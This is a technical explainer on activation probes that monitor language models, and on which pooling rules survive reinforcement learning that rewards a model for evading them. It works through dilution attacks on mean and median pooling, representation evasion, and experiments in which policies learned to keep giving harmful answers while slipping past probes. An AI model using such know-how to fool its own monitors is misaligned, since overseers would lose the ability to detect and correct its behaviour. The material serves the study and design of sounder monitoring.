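# Which Activation Probes Hold Up When a Language Model Is Trained by Reinforcement Learning to Evade Them

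## Activation probes and the pressure that training puts on them

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a text to estimate whether the text has some property, such as being deceptive or helping with a crime. Developers like probes because they take very little compute to run and use information beyond the finished text. Probes can become unreliable when their outputs are used to train the model they monitor. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces responses and receives a score for each, a model that is penalized for setting off the probe may stop the behaviour the probe is meant to detect, or it may continue the behaviour without setting off the probe. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models against probes to find out which happens, and some probe designs have held up far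 better than others.

### From text to a score

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. They chose that layer by cross-validation. By that depth, a token's vector also carries information about the text before it, so even the activation at a comma can reflect what the sentence is about.

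The simplest probe is linear. For the activation $x_j$ at token $j$ it computes the score

$$s_j = \sigma(w \cdot x_j + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weight vector $w$ has as many entries as the activation. The probe multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and adds a constant $b$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ then maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. Results of −3, 0 and 3 give scores of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. The vector $w$ defines a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far the activation lies along that direction.

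Fitting the probe means finding $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. Gupta and Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, sampled 300 harmful and 300 normal responses from a model whose safety training they had removed. They gave every token the label of its response, $y_j = 1$ for harmful and $y_j = 0$ for normal, and adjusted the probe to minimise the binary cross-entropy over all tokens:

$$-\left[\,y_j \log s_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-s_j)\,\right]$$

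A harmful token with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes count most. The labelling is crude because every token in a harmful answer, even a comma, is labelled harmful. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) instead fitted their probes by combining the values from all tokens into one score with a pooling rule, such as the mean, and comparing only that score with the label of the whole text. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe replaces the single weighted sum with a small neural network, so the boundary between good and bad activations can curve. Gupta and Jenner's network has a hidden layer of 512 units.

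Probes need little extra compute because the monitored model has to compute its activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than monitors built from medium-sized language models.

### Counting what a probe catches

To classify responses with a probe, somebody sets a threshold and flags the responses that score above it. Suppose a probe scores 300 bad responses and 300 good ones, and three of the good ones exceed the threshold. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of good responses wrongly flagged, is then 3/300, or 1%. If 288 of the bad responses exceed the same threshold, recall, the share of bad responses flagged, is 288/300, or 0.96. Gupta and Jenner measured that recall for a linear probe that averages its token scores on Llama 2 7B, before the model was trained against the probe. The evasion rate is one minus recall at the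 stated FPR, here 0.04. If the probe later catches only 120 of 300 bad responses from a changed model at 1% FPR, the evasion rate is 0.60.

With samples of this size, the threshold depends on the three or four highest-scoring good responses. A recall of 0.96 measured on 300 responses has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so a difference of a point or two between probes means little. The FPR needs to be low because good responses vastly outnumber bad ones in ordinary use. If a thousand out of a million responses are bad, a probe with a recall of 0.96 and an FPR of 1% correctly flags 960 bad responses and wrongly flags 9,990 good ones.

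Recall also depends on the test set. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at 1% FPR (the best language-model monitor they tried caught 55%). They fitted the probe on synthetic conversations and tested it on quite different data, most of it real. A probe can therefore miss a lot even when no model has learned to evade it, so an evasion rate after training should be reported with the rate before training.

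### Reinforcement learning and the group-relative advantage

Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the model that writes the responses, called the policy. The policy responds to a prompt, and a reward function assigns the response a single number. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the tokens of high-reward responses more likely. The algorithm works the same way however the reward is computed, so when a probe's score contributes a penalty, no gradient passes through the probe. The policy therefore gets no direct information about which change in its activations would lower the score, but whatever happens to lower the penalty becomes more frequent.

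A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimisation, trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the yardstick. Response $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

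$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Every token of the response gets the same advantage. A positive one makes these tokens more likely in future, a negative one less likely. A further term, the KL penalty, charges the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of itself, which limits how far any reward can pull it.

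Suppose the policy writes eight bad responses to one prompt, all equally good at the task, and each flag lowers the reward by one point. If the probe flags five of them, the rewards are −1 five times and 0 three times, with a mean of −0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the three missed responses an advantage of +1.29 and the five flagged ones −0.77. Training then favours whatever distinguishes the missed responses from the flagged ones. If the probe flags all eight or none, the rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

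Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, made this exact for rewards of 0 and 1. With $k$ rewarded responses in a group of $G$, the update points from the unrewarded responses towards the rewarded ones, and its size is scaled by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.5 at an even split, 0.33 when one response differs from the other seven, and zero when all agree. On Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until mixed ones fill the batch.

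The same arithmetic applies to a probe with a recall of 0.96. If its misses fall at random, it catches all eight bad responses in 0.96⁸, or 72%, of groups, and those groups give training no information about how to evade it. The remaining 28% contain at least one miss. When there is exactly one, its advantage is +2.65, against −0.38 for each of the seven others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the field, describes the general bias behind this, which is that when rewards vary little, their small standard deviation makes the advantage large. Real misses probably cluster on certain prompts and phrasings, which would make groups with a miss rarer than 28% but also give the misses a common pattern for training to amplify.

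Most rewards also include a task score. If the probe flags every response in a group, it lowers all their rewards by the same amount. This penalty cancels out when the rewards are compared within the group, so the policy learns from the task score as if there were no probe.

### How a probe's verdict reaches the weights

The most direct way to connect a probe to training is through a term in the reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared a progressive penalty, which grows in proportion to the probe's score, with a thresholded penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount when the probe flags a response. A progressive penalty differs between responses even when all of them lie on the same side of the threshold, so the unanimous groups in the example above would mostly disappear. The policy would then get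 more training signal from the probe, and with it more information about the probe itself.

Using a probe in training is closer to current practice than it may sound. In the discussion under Nanda (2026), *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, one participant pointed out that a conventional reward model with a linear output is more or less a probe on the last layer of a language model. The participants disagreed about how much engineering work training with probes would take. Nanda expected frontier companies to find it annoying enough that they would want a significant gain first, because the developer must either run the probe while the policy writes or pass the finished responses through the model again. Another participant thought the work would take a few days.

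A probe can also decide which data the policy learns from. Wong and colleagues tested this as screening, dropping flagged responses from the training batch. A dropped response earns no negative advantage, but a bad response that the probe misses stays in the batch and keeps its full task reward. Training therefore still favours responses that the probe misses, though less strongly than it would with a penalty. If a developer retrains the model on problematic conversations that a probe flags in public use, as Gupta and Jenner anticipate, the probe also becomes part of the training signal, with a delay of weeks or months.

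Training can also put pressure on a probe less directly, through the preference labels. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, fitted a linear probe for deception on 5% of their data and used it to help label the rest. The probe's output determined which lies would go to a careful reviewer. In the simulated preferences, an undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, so the labeller preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. A separate reward model learned these preferences, and GRPO then trained the policy against the reward model. The lies the probe missed therefore affected the reward, even though the probe did not run during reinforcement learning.

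Developers can also put pressure on a probe without training against it, by training several candidate models and releasing the one with the cleanest probe readings. Gupta and Jenner raise this possibility. Choosing one of 16 candidates conveys at most four bits of information about the probe. That is very little compared with a run such as those of Wong and colleagues, in which the probe can influence training through more than 100,000 responses (400 steps of 256). But the choice can still favour a model that happens to be hard to read, and the effect grows if a team repeats it over many model generations.

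A probe used only at deployment faces pressure from users rather than from training. Kramár and colleagues describe probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini, Google's family of models. Users can rephrase a prompt as often as they like to get past these probes, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do little against attackers who adapt. But users cannot change how the model internally represents a given prompt. These probes also classify the user's text, which the policy does not write. Gupta and Jenner tested only probes on generated text because they expected reinforcement learning to have little control over activations on prompts.

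People disagree about whether probes should be used outside that deployment role. *Intentional design*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting models, proposes using such tools to shape what a model learns from each datapoint. Critics in the discussion under Nanda's essay want to keep the tools out of training so that they can serve as a held-out test for audits. Nanda replies that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that it is an empirical question whether internals make a worse proxy than outputs. He worries less about putting a probe in the reward than about training methods that send gradients through the probe. One commenter guessed the reverse, reasoning that a policy that has learned to evade one probe by trial and error is more likely to evade others too.

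### Three outcomes

Cundy and Gleave quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A probe under training pressure may fail in this way, but it can also keep working as intended.

Training against a probe can stop the bad behaviour, so that the policy gives honest answers or solves the task properly and the probe has nothing left to flag. The behaviour can also continue while the text changes, with the policy writing bad responses of a kind the probe was already prone to miss. Wong and colleagues call this semantic evasion, and it needs no change in how the policy represents any given text. In what they call representation evasion, the activations for a given text change, and a response that would once have set off the probe no longer does. They consider this more worrying because it may also break other tools that depend on the model's internals,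 and nothing in the text reveals the change. A single run can show both kinds of evasion.

Which outcome to expect depends partly on what the honest alternative pays. Say the bad behaviour earns $B$ more task reward than honest work, a flag costs $\lambda$, and the probe has recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$. The behaviour stops paying once

$$\lambda\,(R - F) > B$$

With $B = 1$, $\lambda = 1.5$, $R = 0.96$ and $F = 0.01$, the left side is 1.43, and honest work earns more reward. But $R$ can fall during training. If the policy finds a style of bad response that the probe catches only 40% of the time, the left side drops to 0.59 and the bad behaviour earns more again. Nanda makes the same point informally, arguing that training tends to take the path of least resistance, so a probe only has to be harder to break than the good behaviour is to learn. Gupta and Jenner deliberately rewarded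 the harmful behaviour itself, so the policy had no honest way to earn that reward. This makes their experiment a harsher test than most real training would be.

A developer who watches only the probe cannot tell the outcomes apart, because the number of flags falls in all of them. The developer needs a separate judge of the responses, one that played no part in the reward, to see whether the behaviour has stopped. To tell changed text from changed activations, the developer also needs to run the same responses through the model from before training and compare the probe's scores.

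## How pooling rules differ in what they force a model to change

A token-level probe scores each token in a response, and a pooling rule combines those scores into one verdict. The rule determines how much of the response the policy must change to avoid being flagged. One can calculate much of this before training a model.

### The formulas

Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the token scores of a response and $z_j = w \cdot x_j + b$ the weighted sum behind each score, before the sigmoid. The three simplest rules are

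$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j \qquad \text{median: } \mathrm{med}(s_1,\dots,s_n) \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_j s_j$$

The median is the middle score after sorting, or the midpoint of the two middle scores if $n$ is even. Some probes, such as those of McKenzie et al. and Kramár et al., instead pool the sums $z_j$ and apply the sigmoid once at the end. The maximum comes from the same token either way, but the mean differs somewhat.

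The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every window of $T$ neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

$$\max_i \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{i+t}$$

With $T = 1$ this is the maximum, and with $T = n$ it is the mean. A similar rule, the exponential moving average, updates a running value $e_j = \alpha z_j + (1-\alpha)e_{j-1}$ at each token and uses the highest value as the score. At the usual $\alpha = 0.5$, the latest token has a weight of one half and the one before it a quarter, so only the last few tokens have much weight.

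Softmax pooling takes a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens weigh more:

$$\sum_j a_j z_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{z_j/\phi}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\phi}}$$

The temperature $\phi$ sets how much more. A very high temperature gives the mean and a very low one the maximum.

An attention probe learns the weights separately from the scores. It has a query vector $q$, which determines how much a token counts, and a value vector $v$, which determines what the token contributes:

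$$\sum_j a_j\,(v \cdot x_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{q\cdot x_k}}$$

The number $q \cdot x_j$ is the token's attention logit. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector $y_j$, and then use several attention heads, each with its own $q_h$ and $v_h$, and add up their outputs. Their MultiMax probe replaces the weighted average in each head with a hard maximum:

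$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Each head therefore reports its single highest-scoring token. They use the hard maximum when they run the probe, though not always when they fit it. A further design of theirs, which this section will call the rolling attention probe, computes attention-weighted averages inside short windows and keeps the best window. For one head this is

$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-T+1}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-T+1}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}}$$

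with $T = 10$ and ten heads by default.

Probes with the same name can pool differently. Wong and colleagues say that they use Kramár's multi-max attention probe, but they describe a single head that takes a softmax-weighted average, followed by a maximum over heads. With only one head, the maximum has no effect, so the probe they describe pools like an ordinary attention probe. Gupta and Jenner's attention probe instead uses a full self-attention layer to give each token a score, computed from that token and the ones before it, and then takes the mean, median or maximum of those scores.

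### Which rules are accurate when nobody is evading

McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for detecting high-stakes conversations: the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, the maximum of rolling means over 40 tokens, softmax with a temperature of 5, and attention. They fitted each probe three times. Attention, softmax and the mean performed best, with small differences between them. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, and softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) The mean did best when there was little training data. The last token did badly throughout. The maximum and the rolling means came close to the best three rules on only one dataset, which contained conversations between doctors and patients.

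McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to the property they were detecting. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, and a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring token discards that context. They suggest that specific words may have been enough for detection in the medical conversations.

Other work also finds that the best rule depends on the task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looked for environmental, social and governance content, the last token worked best for environmental content and max pooling worked best for social and governance content. Max pooling there took the largest value of each activation coordinate before any classifier scored the activations. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, shows that this order matters. It put the same small network either before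 or after pooling. Max pooling did worse than mean pooling in nine of twelve settings when applied to raw activations, but better in all twelve when the network processed each token first. In one setting with Llama-3.3-70B, putting the network first raised the AUROC of max pooling from 0.880 to 0.937 and hardly changed that of mean pooling. This fits the design of MultiMax, which also runs a network on each token before taking a maximum.

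A developer who cared only about accuracy would probably use some kind of average to detect a property spread across the text. That choice becomes a problem when the model writing the text is rewarded for a low score.

### Diluting a bad response

In a hypothetical example, a bad response has 200 tokens. The probe scores 120 consecutive tokens at 0.8 each and the other 80 at 0.1 each. Adding 200 neutral tokens that score 0.05 each, without changing the original tokens or their scores, leaves all the harmful content in place.

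The 200 added tokens, which each score 0.05, lower the mean from (120 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.1)/200 = 0.52 to 114/400 = 0.285. The median falls further. It starts at 0.8 because more than half the original tokens score 0.8, and it drops to 0.075 because the two middle tokens then score 0.05 and 0.1. The maximum stays at 0.8. For attention pooling, if the high-scoring tokens have an attention logit of 3 and all others have 0, each high-scoring token gets $e^3 \approx 20$ times the weight of any other, and the pooled score falls only from 0.78 to 0.72.

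| Pooling rule | Original response | Neutral tokens at the end | A neutral token after each original one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.52 | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Softmax, temperature 5 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Attention | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Maximum of rolling means, 40 tokens | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.425 |
| Rolling attention, 10 tokens | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
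| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Among these pooling rules, only rolling means depend a lot on where the neutral tokens go. If they go at the end of the response, the run of 120 high-scoring tokens stays intact, and any window inside it still averages 0.8. If they are spread evenly through the response, they fill half of every window, and the highest average is (0.8 + 0.05)/2 = 0.425. Neutral tokens must be mixed in more finely to lower the average of a shorter window. With alternating blocks of ten neutral and ten harmful tokens, a 40-token window would still average 0.425, but a 10-token window could fall entirely on a harmful block and average 0.8. Using attention weights inside the window removes most of the remaining weakness, because the neutral tokens then hardly count.

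The behavior of softmax pooling depends on the temperature relative to the spread of the sums $z_j$, so a temperature that works for one probe may not work for another. In this example, softmax pooling behaves nearly like the maximum at temperature 1, while at temperature 5 its score falls about as far as the mean score. (The scores in the softmax rows come from pooling the sums $z_j$ and then converting the result to a score.)

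The rules also differ widely in how many neutral tokens it takes to push the pooled score below a threshold of 0.5. Nine are enough for the mean. The median stays above the threshold until the 40th, which drops it from 0.8 to 0.45. Attention pooling stays above it with more than 1,500. Its weights are large but finite, so enough neutral tokens would still lower the score, which would be 0.052 with 900,000 of them.

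Real probes can differ from the example in two ways. First, activations also reflect earlier text, so padding after a harmful passage may itself score well above 0.05, which would make dilution weaker. Second, the example assumes that the added tokens attract no attention, but a real probe may give harmless words a lot of it, which would weaken attention pooling. McKenzie and colleagues show a prompt in which the word "jammer" contributed the most alarming value, but the weight went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes. If the 200 added tokens in the example also had an attention logit of 3, the pooled score would fall to 0.33, close to the mean. Softmax pooling avoids this failure because a token can get a high weight only if it has a high score.

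Gupta and Jenner's self-attention design resists dilution differently. It blends each token's score from everything before it, so neutral tokens after a harmful passage can score high, and even a plain mean can stay high. Neutral text at the very beginning would still lower the mean, because no harmful text precedes it.

### What the policy can learn from each rule

Dilution matters in reinforcement learning because the policy can easily find it by chance. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses with the same harmful content but different amounts of filler, and the probe's threshold is 0.5. With mean pooling, the probe flags a response that scores 0.52 but not a slightly wordier one that scores 0.49, so the next update makes filler more likely. With max pooling, the probe flags all eight, and the penalty cancels out when GRPO compares them.

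Under max pooling, partial progress also doesn't lower the score. If the policy rewrites 119 of the 120 high-scoring tokens, the response still scores 0.8. Even a penalty proportional to the score therefore doesn't reward those changes, though it would reward each one under mean pooling. To get below the threshold, the policy has to produce a response in which every token scores below it, and it has to do this by chance at least once before training can reinforce it.

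This agrees with Gupta and Jenner, who rewarded evasion directly and found that probes with mean or median pooling mostly failed, while attention probes and probes with maximum pooling kept working. They believe the policy starts by finding tokens that look innocuous to the grader and score low on the probe, which does not lower the maximum score.

The maximum has an advantage only when training lowers the scores of some tokens but not others. If training shifts the policy's activations so that $z_j$ falls by the same amount $\delta$ at every token, without changing the text, then the maximum of the sums also falls by $\delta$. So do the mean, the median, the rolling means and the softmax average, whose weights do not change when all sums move together. An attention probe's output also falls by $\delta$ if its values fall by $\delta$ and its weights do not change. In the example, a shift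 of 2.77 lowers every score of 0.8 to 0.2, including the maximum. No pooling rule can recover a signal that has gone from all the tokens. Wong and colleagues saw activations shift in this way during training against their attention-pooled probe. Training could also lead the policy to write harmful content in a way that scores low at every token from the start, and pooling would not help there either.

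### The price of a maximum

When a probe takes the maximum score over all tokens, one stray token can trigger a false alarm. Attention pooling is less sensitive to single tokens, but it can have the same problem. When McKenzie and colleagues tested their attention probe by hand, it classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and removing the word "emergency" reversed the classification.

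A longer text has more tokens that could wrongly score above the threshold. Suppose a maximum has a false positive rate of 1% on harmless texts of 200 tokens, and errors on different tokens are independent. At the same threshold, the rate is $1 - 0.99^2$, or 2%, for 400 tokens and 9.6% for 2,000. Errors on neighbouring tokens are surely correlated, so the real increase should be slower. A developer who calibrates the threshold on short responses and then trains a policy whose responses get longer will flag more and more harmless ones. Recalibrating on harmless texts of the new length fixes the rate but raises the threshold, so more bad responses will score below it. With the mean, the threshold has to be lowered as dilution reduces the scores of bad responses, and the scores of harmless responses limit how far it can drop.

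Averaging scores over a sliding window is a compromise between averaging the whole reply and taking its highest token score. A single token at 0.8 among tokens at 0.05 raises a 40-token average only to 0.07, so it takes a run of suspicious tokens to trigger an alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a sliding average for this reason, in linear probes that can cut off a model's reply partway through. Some form of maximum is hard to avoid in that use, because stopping a reply can't be undone. The highest score so far determines whether the reply is stopped, and harmless text added afterwards makes no difference.

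Taking the maximum score across tokens also makes a classifier harder to train. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier system for stopping harmful replies, points out that only the highest-scoring token passes a gradient back to the classifier, which can make training unstable. To address this, that system combined the maximum with an ordinary loss on every token. The newer system instead weights each token's loss by how confidently the probe classifies it as harmful, so a confident mistake in a harmless text adds a lot to the loss.

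A probe fitted on individual tokens can fail when its scores are then pooled by the maximum. Gupta and Jenner tried this with a neural-network probe, and its recall was zero at every false positive rate up to 20%. When a probe is fitted token by token, a few very high scores on harmless text add little to the training loss, but any one of them can set the maximum for a whole response. After they refitted the probe on the average of each response's $k$ highest token scores, its recall was 0.964 at a 1% false positive rate.

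### Long prompts in Gemini

The largest test of these trade-offs did not involve reinforcement learning. Kramár and colleagues needed their cyberattack probes to work on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can be up to a million tokens long. The activations from long prompts did not fit in accelerator memory, and the workarounds made training 22 times as expensive. So they looked for a pooling rule that would let probes trained only on short prompts work on long ones.

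The test prompts contained short harmful requests before, after or inside large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each probe's threshold came from separate, mostly short validation data, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as a missed attack. The last column below gives the results for attacks that another model disguised.

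| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 44.78% |
| Attention, switched to MultiMax after training | 0.0% | 43.97% | 3.94% |
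| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 14.15% |

Mean pooling missed nearly every attack, as expected when a short request is averaged with a large amount of code. Ordinary attention pooling was not much better. In Kramár and colleagues' results it raised no false alarms and missed seven attacks in eight, although they write that it overtriggers on long contexts. This pattern fits dilution in a context so long that even a twentyfold weight is too little. After training on long prompts, the same kind of probe missed only 1.34% of attacks, so with the right data it can learn weights that are extreme enough.

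MultiMax, which pools by taking the pure maximum, missed almost nothing but flagged 7.76% of harmless long prompts. With 20 heads instead of the default ten, it flagged 82.14% of them, presumably because each additional head is another chance for a stray token to score high. MultiMax pooling also made results vary more between training runs. Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling attention probe, which has a slightly higher overall error than the same probe with MultiMax pooling but much narrower error bars.

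The best choice of pooling rule depends on how serious a missed attack is. When misses counted a fifth as much, ordinary attention pooling had the third-lowest overall error of the fifteen classifiers compared, although it missed 92% of long attacks. The new designs help when the text changes after training, but on public datasets where the test data resembled the training data, ordinary attention pooling did slightly better than the MultiMax variants.

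These pooling rules helped much less against disguised requests. For the adaptive attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, and a separate model checked that the answer was still harmful. Rolling attention missed 42.46% of these attacks, and the mean missed 47.56%. The two probes with low miss rates in the last column achieved them by flagging a large share of all inputs, including at least 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Pooling made a much larger difference on older, publicly known jailbreaks, where the mean missed 70.48% and attention and rolling attention each missed about 2.4%. This may be because some of these jailbreaks work by attaching extra text to the request.

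These tests changed only the inputs and kept Gemini's weights fixed. The results are good evidence that mean pooling fails under dilution and that windows and learned weights can prevent this failure. However, they cannot show how any of these probes would perform against a model whose activations change during training.

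## Experiments that reward a model for evading the probe

Gupta and Jenner tested whether training exploits these weaknesses by rewarding a policy for answering harmful requests well without triggering a probe. They repeated the experiment with different architectures and pooling rules. The results are fairly clear for mean, median and attention pooling, but harder to interpret for max pooling, because those runs either ended in gibberish or left the policy about as easy to catch as before.

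### The reward

Gupta and Jenner used three open models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They fine-tuned the models to remove their refusals, then fitted static probes, which stay unchanged during reinforcement learning. The activations came from layer 10 in Llama 2, layer 12 in Llama 3 and layer 20 in Qwen.

GRPO trained the policy on harmful prompts only, with eight responses to each prompt. With the default weights, a response earned the reward

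$$R = -0.8\,P + 1.0\,B + 2.0\,L$$

The probe term $P$ compares each token's score $s_j$ with a threshold $\tau$, which gives a one if the score is higher and a zero if it is not. The pooling rule then combines these ones and zeros:

$$P = \mathrm{pool}\big(\mathbb{1}[s_1>\tau],\,\dots,\,\mathbb{1}[s_n>\tau]\big)$$

With mean pooling, $P$ is therefore the share of tokens that score above the threshold. Probes usually pool the scores first instead, and then compare the result with a threshold.

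The behaviour term $B$ comes from StrongREJECT, a language-model grader that scores from 1 to 5 how fully a response answers a harmful request. Gupta and Jenner rescaled the score to run from −0.5 to 0.5. The length term keeps responses close to 200 tokens:

$$L = e^{-\left(\frac{n-200}{10}\right)^2}$$

Without the behaviour term, the policy often produced gibberish. Without the length term, it often shortened its responses until they said nothing meaningful.

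The length term also limits what the experiment can show about dilution. It falls from 1 at 200 tokens to 0.37 at 210 and 0.02 at 220. With the default weights, adding 20 tokens to a 200-token response lowers the reward by 1.96 points, while the policy can gain at most 1.8 points from the other two terms together, so it could not raise its reward by appending a long stretch of neutral text. Any neutral tokens had to replace other text, which is a harder way to lower an average. Because the length was fixed, the experiment also did not test how the extra false alarms in longer responses affect a max-pooled probe.

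In early experiments, Wong and colleagues found that mean-pooled probes and probes on the last token were highly sensitive to response length, and that the policy easily evaded them as its responses got longer. They give this as a reason for switching to attention pooling.

### A stress test of the monitor

Gupta and Jenner call their work "primarily a stress-test of the monitor" rather than a realistic assessment of ordinary training, because they reward the model for the harmful behaviour itself. If a probe fails under these conditions, a model can learn to evade it through reinforcement learning, but the failure does not show how often this would happen in a normal run.

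They place the method between two other kinds of test. A search for prompts that get past a probe may fail only because the search was weak, while attacks that optimise a model's internal values directly may be stronger than anything the probe will face in practice. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) used stronger, gradient-based attacks in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* and found that probes can fail completely, that some architectures are more robust than others, and that evasion can reduce performance on a complex task.

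The training runs were modest. To compare probes on Llama 2, Gupta and Jenner trained on 1,000 prompts. They changed the probe's threshold three times, once after every two passes through the prompts, which implies six to eight passes, or 48,000 to 64,000 responses. Each pass took 165 minutes on a single H100 GPU, so a run took roughly 16 to 22 hours. They also tried twelve combinations of weights for the probe and behaviour terms.

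### Nine probes on Llama 2

The table gives the share of harmful responses that each probe missed at 1% FPR, before and after training, and the average StrongREJECT score after training. Each row comes from a separate policy trained against only that row's probe.

| Probe | Pooling rule | Evasion rate before | Evasion rate after | StrongREJECT score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean | 0.04 | 0.594 | 3.72 |
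| Linear | Median | 0.05 | 0.687 | 4.47 |
| Linear | Maximum | 0.02 | 0.994 | 1.0 |
| MLP | Mean | 0.048 | 0.892 | 4.37 |
| MLP | Median | 0.045 | 0.559 | 4.36 |
| MLP | Maximum | 0.036 | 0.998 | 1.0 |
| Attention | Mean | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4.04 |
| Attention | Median | 0.01 | 0.012 | 4.42 |
| Attention | Maximum | 0.013 | 0.01 | 4.35 |

The linear and MLP probes with mean or median pooling clearly failed. They missed about 5% of harmful responses before reinforcement learning and between 56% and 89% afterwards, while the policies kept giving substantial answers to harmful requests.

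The two highest evasion rates, 0.994 and 0.998, belong to max-pooled probes, but neither shows evasion in any useful sense. These policies had collapsed into writing gibberish, which a probe for harmful content should not flag. Their StrongREJECT score was 1.0, the lowest possible. Gupta and Jenner suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a run with a score below 2.5 should not count as successful evasion.

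All three attention probes caught as many harmful responses after training as before, to within one response in 300. The policies trained against them scored above 4 on StrongREJECT, so they were still giving harmful responses.

The order of the four failed probes probably means little. With 300 test prompts, the rate of 0.594 has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. When Gupta and Jenner repeated some shorter runs with five random seeds, evasion rates deviated by less than five points, and the reward weights mattered more than the seed. Median pooling did worse than mean pooling for the linear probe and better for the MLP probe. In the dilution example, the median fell much further than the mean, but that example set no limit on how much text the policy could add.

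The MLP probe's curved decision boundary didn't protect it either. Gupta and Jenner conclude that aggregation matters much more than probe architecture. That is true of linear and MLP probes, but a linear probe ended at 0.594 while an attention probe with the same mean pooling ended at 0.02. The difference must come from the self-attention layer, which takes earlier tokens into account when scoring each token, before the probe takes the mean.

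The attention probes of McKenzie and colleagues and of Kramár and colleagues have no such layer and use attention only to weight the tokens, so the experiment is only indirect evidence for those probes.

### Llama 3 and Qwen

For the two larger models, Gupta and Jenner tested three probes each and reported the best results from a random search over reward weights.

| Model | Probe | Evasion rate before | Evasion rate after | StrongREJECT score after |
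|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Linear, mean | 0.04 | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Linear, maximum | 0.006 | 0.058 | 4.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | Attention, mean | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Linear, mean | 0.006 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Linear, maximum | 0.006 | 0.044 | 4.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Attention, mean | 0.004 | 0.018 | 4.5 |

The mean-pooled probe failed again, but the answers also got worse. Llama 3 scored 2.8, just above the cutoff of 2.5, but elsewhere in the paper Gupta and Jenner treat a score below 3 as a sign that the policy has become unhelpful. By that standard, the Llama 3 run would not count as evasion.

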